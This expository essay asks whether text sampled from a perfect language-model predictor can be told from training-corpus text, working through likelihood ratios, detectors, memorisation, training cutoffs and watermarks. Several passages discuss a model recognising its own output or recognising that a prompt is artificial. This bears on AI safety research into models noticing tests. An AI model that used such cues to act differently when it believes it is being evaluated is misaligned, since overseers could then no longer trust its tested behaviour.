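# Whether text sampled from a perfect predictor would show that it was sampled

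## How a language model assigns probabilities to text and samples from them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. To write, they compute these probabilities, pick the next word at random in proportion to them, add it to the text, and repeat. The probabilities come from training on an enormous collection of text, much of it written by people. The model's writing is therefore an imitation of that collection, which raises the question of whether someone who sees only the writing could tell it from the real thing. This question can be made unusually precise for language models because both the imitation and the original are probability distributions over texts.

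### Tokens, and the loop that produces text

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is usually about a word long in English but tends to be shorter in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers.

One example starts with the words "So long and thanks for". A model might give probability 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Suppose the program randomly draws "all". It appends that token and runs the model again on the longer text, and the model now gives 0.77 to "the", 0.17 to "your", 0.04 to "our" and 0.02 to "of". The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

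By the second pass, "all" is part of the context. Nothing in the input labels it as a token the model drew, or "thanks" as a token somebody typed. Chat products do insert markers for whose turn it is, but the markers are also tokens, and whoever controls the input can put any text after them. To treat its own words differently from other people's, a model has to infer from the text which words are its own.

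*Plain sampling* draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Developers often change the probabilities before the draw, for instance by discarding unlikely tokens (*truncated sampling*), and this change leaves its own trace in the text.

### The probability of a whole text

Next-token probabilities multiply together into a probability for an entire text. This is the chain rule:

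$$Q(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N) = Q(x_1)\, Q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots Q(x_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_{N-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In the example, the chance that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The resulting distribution over whole texts is the *model distribution*, Q. Plain sampling produces each text with exactly its probability under Q, because the loop draws each token with the probability given by its factor.

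The training text came from people writing for many reasons, editors, software that collected web pages, and filters that discarded some of those pages. We can treat all of this as one process that produces each possible text with some probability. These probabilities, P, are the *source distribution*. This is an idealisation, and nobody can write P down, but the chain rule still applies to it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, point out that the rule holds for any process that generates text, whether or not it works from left to right. If a novelist writes the last chapter first, each word in the finished book still has some probability given the words before it. P and Q therefore factor in the same way, and we can compare them token by token. A model whose Q equals P is an *exact predictor*.

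### Training by log loss

Training pushes Q towards P by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce a score called the *log loss*. The model receives a piece of corpus text (text from the source, as opposed to text a model sampled) and computes probabilities for the next token at every position. The *surprisal* of the token that actually came next is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.44 has a surprisal of 0.82 nats, one with probability 0.08 has 2.53, and one with probability 1 has zero. The log loss is the average surprisal per token over corpus text.

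During training, after the program scores a prediction, it ignores what the model would have written and supplies the correct token before moving to the next position. This is usually called teacher forcing, as the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* notes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a model trained this way as a passive observer of a distribution that it cannot affect. Because the model always continues corpus text and never its own, training does not directly reward it for learning what its own text looks like.

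### A language with two tokens

The remaining definitions are easier to follow with numbers. Take a language that has only the tokens "a" and "b", and a source that produces "a" with probability 0.7 every time, whatever came before. The surprisal of an "a" is 0.357 nats and that of a "b" is 1.204. Seven tokens in ten are "a", so the average comes to

$$0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.3 \times 1.204 \approx 0.611 \text{ nats}$$

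That average is the *entropy* of the source, the mean surprisal per token when the tokens come from the same distribution as the probabilities. A model also has an entropy, computed the same way from its own next-token probabilities.

Now suppose a model has learned that "a" has probability 0.6. On text from the source its log loss is 0.632 nats. The excess over 0.611, about 0.022 nats per token, is the *KL divergence* of the model from the source:

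$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more probable a text is under P than under Q, averaged over texts drawn from P. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, explain that log loss equals the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence, all per token. This relation holds for English as well as for the two-token language.

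So a log loss above zero is not necessarily a fault. The source is partly random, and no amount of training can bring a model's log loss below 0.611 nats in this language. An exact predictor achieves this minimum. For real text, nobody knows the minimum, so nobody can calculate the KL divergence from the log loss. Braverman and colleagues treat the divergence as an unknown small quantity and ask what follows if it is no larger than some bound.

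The order of the two distributions also matters. Training reduces KL(P‖Q), an average over text from the source. For someone reading a model's output, the relevant average is KL(Q‖P), because that text comes from Q. The two are close in the example (0.0216 and 0.0226), but one can be small while the other is infinite. Suppose a model matches the source except that it gives 1% of its probability to a third token, "c", which the source never produces. Its log loss is only 0.01 nats above the floor, which is better than the model with 0.6, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the model can produce a token that the source cannot. A single "c" proves that a text did not come from the source, and a sample of 100 tokens contains at least one about 63% of the time.

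### Typical text is not the most probable text

If we draw 100 tokens from the two-token source, the most probable single result is a hundred "a"s, since changing any "a" to a "b" lowers the probability. Its probability is $0.7^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-16}$. Any particular string with seventy "a"s and thirty "b"s is roughly 110 billion times less probable, but there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ such strings, and together they account for nearly 9% of the total probability. Strings with sixty to eighty "a"s account for about 98%.

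A long sample almost always looks like a mixture in about the right proportions, not like the likeliest string, and its average surprisal is close to the entropy, 0.611 nats. Information theorists call such texts *typical*. The string of "a"s has an average surprisal of only 0.357 nats. It is so predictable that a reader who received it would have good reason to doubt that it was sampled from this source, even though no other string is more probable.

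In the two-token language the draws are independent, so the result follows from the ordinary law of large numbers. Real models are harder to analyze because each distribution depends on every token drawn so far. Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version for these models, assuming only that no token a model can produce has a probability below some fixed minimum. As a sampled text grows longer, its average surprisal converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model computed along the way. They then generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, two models with public weights, and the gap between the two averages stayed within about two standard deviations throughout. This held even where the texts had become repetitive and ungrammatical, so a text can be typical of a model even when it is badly written.

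The two averages need not agree on text that the model did not write. For an article from *Harper's Magazine*, the average surprisal under Llama was several standard deviations above the average entropy. Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because Mudireddy and colleagues computed each entropy from only the 100 most likely tokens but still counted the high surprisal of tokens outside that list.

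An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* deviated in the other direction. Llama had evidently memorised the book, since the entropy of its predictions averaged 0.11 bits per token (about 0.08 nats) and the surprisal of the actual words was even lower. The excerpt is the closest real-text equivalent to the string of "a"s. The researchers estimate that if Llama sampled from its own predictions, it would depart from Carroll's wording after about 100 tokens.

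### Base models and post-trained models

A *base model* has been trained only to predict a corpus, as described above. A *post-trained model* is a base model that developers have trained further on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions, so that it acts as an assistant.

The comparison between P and Q applies to base models, which are trained to match the distribution of a corpus. When developers reward answers for being helpful or correct, they are no longer trying to match that distribution, so a post-trained model can differ by design from the source of its original training text.

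### The question

The claim that a model can tell when it is generating appears in a short remark by janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. The post, by a pseudonymous writer on language models, is about whether training makes a model care only about the next token. In passing, janus reports that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, as opposed to predicting text that already exists, and explains that this is possible because "generated text drifts off distribution" and so differs from the training corpus. (By janus's own account GPT-4 wrote most of the post's wording under human direction, so the remark about generated text may itself be generated text.)

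This contains two claims. The first is about how models behave, and a commenter on the post immediately doubted it. The second is that samples from Q differ statistically from samples from P. Drift therefore requires either an imperfect model, whose Q differs from P, or a sampling rule that departs from Q. If the model is a perfect predictor, so that Q equals P, and every token comes from plain sampling, it is not obvious what would show that the text was sampled. Real models are not perfect predictors, so there is also the question of how large a trace they leave and whether anything can detect it.

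"Anything" covers three different kinds of reader. The first is the outside detector, a person or program that has a finished text and must say where it came from. No detector has P itself, but it can collect as much human writing as it likes for comparison, and if the model's weights are public, it can compute Q for every token. Mudireddy and colleagues propose a detector of this sort, which attributes a text to a model if the text's average surprisal is no more than three standard deviations above the average entropy.

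As a language model continues a text, it processes all the tokens so far at every step, including its own. In principle, it could detect how well each token fitted the prediction it had just made. Base and post-trained models seem to differ here. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of OLMo-3's predictions at successive stages of training, both on text it had generated and on text by other models. The base model showed essentially no difference between the two. After the first stage of post-training, the model's predictions had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text, at least when its own text was in the assistant's part of a conversation.

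The text may also contain characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, have a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job at Nexus Corp. To write the next sentence well, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The paper treats the assistant that users talk to as the same general kind of character, refined by post-training. A character may say that it lives in generated text even when the text so far contains no trace of sampling. The model may give that statement a high probability because stories about such discoveries are common in the corpus, or because post-training has taught the model to write as an AI. Conversely, the model's predictions may shift in response to a trace while the characters keep talking about the job.

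## Why samples from an exact predictor say nothing about their origin

An exact predictor that writes by plain sampling produces every possible text as often as the source does, so the text gives a reader no evidence of which one produced it. The idea predates today's language models. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the goal of AI as M = L, where L is the distribution of a person's replies in Turing's imitation game and M is the distribution of the machine's. The argument for language models uses only the chain rule and Bayes' rule, but its premises are demanding and may not hold for real systems.

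### From next-token predictions to whole texts

Suppose that after every possible beginning of a text, the model gives each next token the same probability as the source does. The chain rule then multiplies the same factors for P and Q, so Q(x) = P(x) for every text x. In the two-token language, the source and a model that has learned the correct 0.7 both give "aab" a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.

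The step also works in reverse. To get the probability of "b" after "aa", we add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with "aab" and divide by the total for texts that begin with "aa". Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write out this sum and use a next-token model and its distribution over texts interchangeably. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, also treat the two as interchangeable, but assume that every sequence has at least a tiny probability. Without that assumption, the source never produces some beginnings, and P doesn't define what should follow them. A model could predict anything after such a beginning and still be exact. This doesn't affect plain sampling, because the model could reach such a beginning only by drawing a token to which it gives probability zero.

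Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, points out that if a model's next-token loss is perfectly optimal, its generations must have exactly the same distribution as the data. This is because log loss is minimized only when the KL divergence between P and Q is zero, which requires them to be equal. Greenblatt adds that no language model we will ever care about is perfect in this sense, and most of the post's argument on this point concerns models that are merely very good.

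The equality also holds for texts that a person began and a model finished. If the first 200 tokens come from the source and an exact predictor adds the rest, every factor in the chain rule is still the source's conditional probability, so the complete text has distribution P. A reader therefore can't tell from the text whether a model wrote part of it, or where that part begins.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

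A reader can judge whether a text was sampled from the predictor or came from the corpus by comparing its probability in each case. The *likelihood ratio* Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more probable the text x is as a sample than as corpus text.

The flawed model of the two-token language gives "a" a probability of 0.6, while the source gives it 0.7. A particular string of 100 tokens with sixty "a"s is therefore about 9.6 times more probable as a sample from this model than as corpus text, and one with seventy "a"s is about 8.7 times less probable. For an exact predictor, both ratios are 1. The ratio is also 1 for a string of a hundred "a"s, which would be surprising but is equally improbable as a sample or as corpus text.

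Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a conclusion:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{sampled} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{corpus} \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{sampled})}{\Pr(\text{corpus})} \times \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the reader's *prior odds*, the odds before reading the text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, illustrates how much they matter with a detector that flags 95% of AI-generated essays and 5% of human ones. A flag is thus 19 times as probable for an AI-generated essay. If only 1% of the essays are AI-generated, a flag moves the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of about 16%. If half of them are, the probability after a flag is 95%.

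A detector built to separate an exact predictor's samples from corpus text flags both at the same rate, so a flag doesn't change the odds that a text was sampled. A reader who put the probability at 1% before seeing the flag should still put it at 1% afterward.

Reading more text does not help a judge tell an exact predictor from a person. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* describes a simplified Turing test in which a coin flip decides whether a person or a machine produces a single stream of text. The judge reads one token at a time and can give a verdict or ask for another. Because the coin is fair, the logarithm of the judge's odds equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is a running total with one term per token. For an exact predictor, each term is ln 1, or zero, so the total stays at zero however many tokens the judge reads.

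### The best possible detector

Schnell works out how well any detector could do, starting with one that has the exact probability of every text under both distributions, P and Q. If the two sources are equally common, the best rule is to choose the source that gives the text the higher probability. This rule is wrong when the text came from the other source, so each text x contributes ½ min{P(x), Q(x)} to the error rate.

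Added up over all texts, the smaller of the two probabilities measures how much the distributions overlap. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)| = 1 - \sum_x \min\{P(x), Q(x)\}$$

It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, such as "the text has at least 66 'a's". The lowest possible error rate is then

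$$\frac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)\bigr)$$

With one token from the two-token language, the distance between the source and the flawed model is 0.1, and the best detector is wrong 45% of the time. With 100 tokens, the distance is about 0.71 and the error falls to about 15%. A detector can avoid all mistakes only if the distance is 1, meaning no text is possible under both distributions.

For an exact predictor, the distance is zero at every length, and every rule for telling samples from corpus texts has an error rate of one half, the same as tossing a coin. If A is the set of texts that a rule labels "sampled", the rule correctly labels a fraction Q(A) of the samples and mislabels a fraction P(A) of the corpus texts. These fractions are equal, so any gain in accuracy on the samples comes with an equal loss on the corpus texts. A rule that flags every text containing a semicolon therefore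 has the same error rate as the most sophisticated classifier possible.

The figure of one half applies only when the two sources are equally common. If 90% of the texts are samples, someone who always answers "sampled" without reading any of them is wrong only 10% of the time.

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, had earlier set detection up as a hypothesis test in which the default hypothesis is that the text is authentic. They fix the rate of false alarms and ask how often the best test misses a generated text. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a miss shrinks roughly as

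$$e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

where n is the number of tokens. The divergence falls along with the log loss, so a model with a lower log loss is harder to detect by this measure. Real tokens are not independent, but the researchers argue that a similar result holds when they aren't, with a long-run average in place of the divergence.

When the divergence is zero, the exponent is also zero, and we no longer need the approximation or the independence assumption. A test that wrongly flags 5% of corpus texts as sampled also flags 5% of the samples and misses the other 95%, however long the texts are.

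### Why cleverness does not help

Any test computes a result from the text, and the probability of a given result is the total probability of all the texts that lead to it. Each of those texts is equally probable under P and Q, so the result is too, however subtle the test. This holds even if the test uses random coin flips, because the flips don't depend on the text's origin. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Xie summarizes in lectures at Duke University as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

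For example, Mudireddy and colleagues proposed a detector that compares average surprisal with average entropy. Long samples from an exact predictor nearly always pass, and long corpus texts pass exactly as often.

Cao and Vempala's work contains a different route to the same conclusion. They define a *distinguisher* as a function that reads a stretch of k tokens together with everything before it and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on the source's, averaged over positions in the text. They prove that any distinguisher with an advantage can be turned into a better model. The recipe is to take the model's possible continuations, lower the probability of those that the distinguisher flags, and rescale the rest so that the probabilities still add up to one. For an advantage α, this lowers the log loss by at least α²/4k nats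 per token. An exact predictor's log loss is already as low as possible, so no distinguisher can have an advantage over it. (The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. An advantage of 0.1 on stretches of 100 tokens guarantees only 0.000025 nats per token, so a detectable flaw may cost a model almost nothing in training.)

#### The model's own activations

Generating the text does not put the model in a better position than an outside detector to identify the text as sampled, because the model receives only an unlabelled token from each random draw.

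*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that in the standard language model design, the network's internal state at each position (its *activations*) depends only on the tokens up to that position. Apart from rounding, the activations are therefore the same whether the model sampled those tokens or somebody typed them.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) shows that the activations don't lose any information either. It proves that, for almost all parameter values, two different texts never lead to the same final state. The researchers found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the activations at a single layer. The activations are therefore another encoding of the text. This encoding may make some properties much easier to detect, which helps a great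 deal when sampling has left a trace. Sampling from an exact predictor leaves no trace in the text, and a classifier that reads the activations is still a test computed from that text.

#### Asking questions

Turing's judge, unlike a detector, could ask questions and use each answer to choose the next one. Schnell shows that this can only help, because the judge can look for questions that the two sources answer differently. The error formula still applies, but to the distributions over whole transcripts that a given way of questioning produces.

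If the model is exact for dialogues, no question can distinguish its answers from a person's. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in 2009, describes a machine that can compute the probability of any string of human language. Given a question q, it produces each answer a with probability P(qa)/P(q), which by definition is how often a person would give that answer. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the judge's choices and of the answers, each given the transcript so far. The judge's choices have the same probabilities whether a person or the machine is answering, because the judge sees only the transcript. The answers have the same probabilities because the model is exact. Mahoney assumes that everyone shares one distribution, which is plainly false. The judge must also ask only questions for which the source defines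 an answer.

#### Checking is easier than writing

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss what happens when a model receives its own samples as input, as it does whenever it writes. They call this a generator-discriminator problem. If the model predicts the world well enough, its output should be indistinguishable from real text. If it is better at recognising real text than at producing it, it may detect that its input is its own output. They expect recognition to be easier, because some things, such as the prime factors of a very large number, are easier to check than to produce.

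Exact prediction can require solving hard problems such as factoring. Cao and Vempala consider the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person with a computer can easily write documents like this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right must write the product before the factors. If it chooses a product without knowing its factors, it must then find them, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large enough numbers. A real model will get them wrong, and anyone who can multiply will be able to detect the error. An exact predictor, by definition, gets them right as often as the source does, so checking the factors doesn't help a reader tell its text from the source's.

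### No evidence is not the same as believing that the text is real

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior odds unchanged, so it gives a reader no reason to assume that the text came from the corpus. Someone who has good reason to think that 90% of the texts in a folder are samples should be 90% confident that any one of them is a sample, both before and after reading it. Only evidence from outside the text, such as a signed record of how the document was made, can change that confidence.

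The same goes for a text that discusses its own origin. People sometimes write stories in which a character announces that the story is machine-generated. If one in 1,000 stories in the corpus contains such an announcement, an exact predictor has to produce such stories at the same rate.

Suppose a folder holds 10,000 stories, of which 9,000 are samples and 1,000 come from the corpus. We expect nine samples and one corpus story to contain the announcement. A reader who finds it should be 90% confident that the story is a sample, just as they should have been before reading it. The announcement is true in nine cases out of ten, but only because 90% of the stories in the folder are samples. In a folder of only corpus stories, it would always be false.

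The announcement would be evidence if the rates differed. If the model produced it in two stories out of 1,000, we would expect 18 samples with the announcement for every corpus story with it, and the reader's confidence would rise to about 95%.

The character's claim is no better evidence when the character argues for it well. The character might notice that the weather always suits the plot and reason carefully from there, but the argument consists of tokens, and stories containing it are exactly as common in the corpus as among the samples. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about a model that simulates people. Some real people believe that they live in a simulation, so an accurate model should give some of its simulated people the same belief. Hubinger and colleagues see a problem only if the belief makes simulated people differ from real ones, for example because the simulated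 people come across direct evidence, such as an inconsistency in their world. An exact predictor's stories contain inconsistencies exactly as often as the source's do.

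## What the argument takes for granted

Text sampled from a perfect predictor shows no sign of having been sampled only if three conditions hold. The model must match the process that produced its training text, rather than just the text itself. The opening must be one that this process could have produced, and the reader must see only the finished text. If any of these conditions fails, a reader can sometimes identify a sample even though the model's predictions were perfect.

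### The training set and the process behind it

Developers can train only on a finite set of documents drawn from P, and the model with the lowest possible log loss on that set reproduces those documents.

Suppose the training set is 1,000 strings of 100 tokens from the two-token language, and a model gives each of these strings a probability of 1/1,000 and every other string zero. The model's log loss on the training set is ln(1,000)/100, or 0.069 nats per token, far below the source's entropy of 0.611. On a new string from the source, its log loss is almost certainly infinite.

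Anyone who has the training set can identify this model's output, because every sample is an exact copy of a string in the set, while a new string from the source has about two chances in 10²¹ of matching one. A reader without the set can't identify the output from a single sample, because a string picked at random from a set drawn from the source is also a draw from the source. Several samples can reveal the model through repetition, since among 40 samples there is a 55% chance that at least two are identical.

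The argument requires a model that matches the process that produced its training data. Hubinger and colleagues compare this process to a camera pointed at the world. The training set is the pictures the camera took, and a model that matches the camera also gives the right probabilities to pictures the camera never took.

Training text also includes defects introduced when it was collected. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes describes models that answer questions about a blog post when the prompt contains only its title. Barnes thinks this happens partly because some training documents are missing text, for example because it was in an image or the processing software removed it. If so, a confident answer about a missing post may be a good prediction, because the corpus also contains responses to text that isn't there.

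Real models do recite some of their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book, told them to continue it verbatim, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, reproducing 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long stretches that matched nearly word for word. But most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

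Larger models memorise more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, including a few in full. A search for exact copies also misses a lot of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing to within five edits.

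Copying is evidence of sampling only if the model copies more often than the source does. The corpus contains many copies and quotations of famous books, so an exact predictor that had written the first line of *Harry Potter* would often go on to the second. An experiment in which someone asks the model for a book doesn't measure whether it copies more often than the source. A long copy of an obscure text that appeared once in the training set would be much stronger evidence, because the source would hardly ever produce it again.

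### Openings the source could not produce

Plain sampling never leads an exact predictor to a beginning that the source could not produce, but a user can type one. After "ac", which the two-token source never produces, one exact predictor might write only "a"s and another only "b"s. A real network's output there depends on its design and on accidents of training.

If the opening is unlikely but possible, P still defines the continuation, but the whole text may show that it was sampled. Suppose users always start the model with "bbb". The source starts that way only 2.7% of the time, so a text that begins with "bbb" is 37 times more probable as a sample than as corpus text. The model's continuation doesn't change this ratio, however long it is, so all of the evidence is in the part that a person typed.

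The right continuation can also be false. Barnes gives the example of a prompt that asks for the results of a very expensive experiment that probably nobody has run. The model should predict what would have followed this prompt if it had been in the training data, and that may well be results somebody made up.

Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the prompt itself. Suppose the input is a news report of something extremely improbable. Either the event happened and a journalist wrote about it, or someone wrote the report to see how a language model would continue it. Corpora contain prompts along with models' replies, so the second explanation has some prior probability. If a genuine report with this wording has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and the same wording in a published collection of prompts has a probability of 10⁻¹², the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is a prompt. An exact predictor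 then has to continue the text as such a collection would, perhaps with further instructions.

This would inconvenience the user, but it isn't a prediction error. It also doesn't mean the model has detected that it is generating, since the published collection of prompts is also part of the corpus.

Hubinger and colleagues consider hiding that an input is a prompt, either by using a second model to discard inputs that look artificial or by attaching dates and web addresses. They doubt that this would work, because some features of real text are easier to check than to fake. They are more hopeful about a model that detects a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the text were real. Whether training produces such a model depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies that determine a network's behaviour where the training data don't. They are quite uncertain about these biases.

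A stranger problem arises if a model treats its input as its own earlier output. It then has to predict what it will write next, and whatever it predicts comes true. If it gives "a" a probability of 1, it writes "a", and the same holds for "b". Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it would be very hard to guarantee anything about such a model's behaviour, though they expect developers to have to solve the problem anyway, because a model with this problem would be useless. An exact predictor that begins with a corpus opening doesn't get into this position by sampling, because P always specifies what comes next.

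### Text written after the cutoff

A model's training text ends at some date, its *cutoff*. A reader who compares the model's samples with articles written after the cutoff is comparing them with a distribution that the model was not trained to match.

Suppose that 5% of new articles mention an unforeseeable event from after the cutoff. An article that mentions it is almost certainly not a sample, unless the prompt supplied the news. A sample is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely as a real new article to leave it out. One omission is therefore very weak evidence, but a hundred independent articles that all leave it out are about 170 times as probable if they are samples. New words and new office-holders would provide the same kind of evidence. Nothing would distinguish the same samples from articles written before the cutoff.

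The cutoff matters for prompts too. Language models predict later tokens from earlier ones, and the order of tokens has no fixed connection with calendar dates. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat a document's date as something the model has to infer. If a prompt bears a date after the cutoff, the text might be genuine and newer than the training set, or it might be fiction written before the cutoff. The training set contains plenty of such fiction but no genuine text from after the cutoff.

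Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but the pattern was erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a story about success in the midterm elections when the date was a year without midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. It is hard to conclude from these results that the model had a clear representation of its own training cutoff, and Hubinger and colleagues hold only weakly that it treated text about the future as fiction.

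They suggest that developers could train a model on documents in chronological order, or date each one, so that it learns to predict text written later than anything it has seen. That might reduce the mismatch with new writing, but it wouldn't tell the model about events that nobody could have predicted.

### Machine text in the corpus

The argument does not require that people wrote the corpus. If part of it is machine text, an exact predictor must produce the same proportion of machine text, including its mannerisms. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) notes, for example, that AI models often use the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and use the word "quietly" more than one might expect.

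Such a mannerism is evidence that a machine wrote the passage, but not evidence about whether the passage came from the corpus or from an exact predictor. Suppose machines wrote 20% of the corpus, and a certain phrase occurs in 30% of the machine texts and 3% of the human ones. The phrase then occurs in 8.4% of corpus texts and in 8.4% of an exact predictor's samples, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for every other feature of a text.

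Machines wrote 71% of the corpus texts that contain the phrase. Suppose that every document in the corpus ends with an honest byline. An exact predictor that writes a text containing the phrase must then name a machine in the byline 71% of the time. Naming a machine every time would be more truthful, since a machine wrote all of the predictor's samples, but it would raise the log loss on the corpus, and the bylines would be a trace. If the text is the only evidence available, the right credence that a machine wrote it is the share of machine authors among corpus texts of that kind.

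Hubinger and colleagues point out that AI systems are putting more text on the internet, so the share written by machines will probably rise. High quality can also suggest a machine author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. A model that matches a recent corpus may therefore predict a machine author for its best writing, even without any trace of sampling.

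Barnes expects that future models will probably be able to recognise when their input was written by a model, and might respond by imitating earlier models whose outputs are in the training data. An exact predictor would be correct to do this wherever machine text in the corpus is followed by more machine text.

### Readers who hold the seed or a key

Readers can also know something that isn't in the text. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*. Someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can rerun the program and check whether it produces the same text. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes NoisePrints, a scheme for image generators that also requires the generation seed.

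A match is overwhelming evidence that the program produced the text. With the right seed, the program produces the text with probability 1, while the source produces a typical 100-token string in the two-token language with probability about e⁻⁶¹. The likelihood ratio is therefore about e⁶¹, or 3 × 10²⁶, for a reader with the seed and 1 for a reader without it. Each token adds its surprisal to the logarithm of the ratio.

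#### How a watermark works

A *watermark* makes this kind of check practical, since the reader needs only a secret key, not the model or the prompt. Some watermarks favour certain words and so change the distribution of the text. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) try to avoid this in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, and begin with a simple scheme that works for a single text.

The company that runs the model shares a secret list of numbers with the detector, one for each token, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. At each position, the program compares the secret number with the model's probability for "a". It writes "a" if the number is no larger than that probability, and "b" otherwise. If the model gives "a" a probability of 0.7 at all three positions, the numbers 0.31, 0.84 and 0.62 produce "aba". Each number has a 70% chance of being at most 0.7, so "a" keeps its original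 probability.

The detector goes through the text with the same list and gives each token a score:

$$s = \ln\frac{1}{u} \ \text{ for "a"}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{1}{1-u} \ \text{ for "b"}$$

For "aba", the scores are 1.17, 1.83 and 0.48. In text unrelated to the list, the average score is 1. In watermarked text, low numbers go with "a" and high numbers with "b", which raises the average to 1 plus the entropy in nats, or 1.611 in the two-token language. So 100 watermarked tokens score about 161 in total, compared with about 100 for unrelated text. Fewer than one unrelated text in half a million would score as high as 161. Real models have far more than two tokens, but the program can write each token as a string of binary digits (17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277) and choose the digits one at a time.

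In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues call a scheme *distortion-free* if each token, averaged over the random key, has exactly the probability that the model gave it. With two small models, their detector could reliably identify passages of 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. It detected only about a quarter of the responses from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. Those responses had lower entropy, and when one token has nearly all the probability, the key has almost no effect on which token is chosen.

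#### Why the model learns nothing without the key

The network computes the probabilities, and the comparison with the secret number happens outside it. The network then receives only the chosen token, just as in ordinary sampling.

To a reader without the list, every possible list is equally likely. Averaged over all of them, the probability of a text is Q(x), the same as without a watermark and, if Q equals P, the same as for corpus text. A better detector or a closer look at the activations can't change this, because the pattern is a relation between the text and the list and isn't in the text alone. Similarly, a single sample from the reciting model looked ordinary to anyone without the training set.

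The guarantee covers one text per list. If the program used the same list again for the same prompt, it would write the same text, which anyone could notice. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes a distortion-free scheme in which the first output determines all the later ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each text at a random place in a long list. If the list has n numbers, the program can typically write about √n texts before it repeats a starting place.

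Christ and colleagues have a more thorough solution. Their program starts each text with ordinary random draws and keeps a running total of the surprisal. Once the total passes a threshold, the opening almost certainly differs from that of any other text. The program then combines this opening with a short secret key to compute the numbers used to draw the remaining tokens, using a function whose outputs no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones. The detector, which has the key, tries each possible opening in turn. Someone without the key can query the model any feasible number of times and still not find out whether it has a watermark, although with unlimited computing time they could try every key.

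#### Watermarks in use

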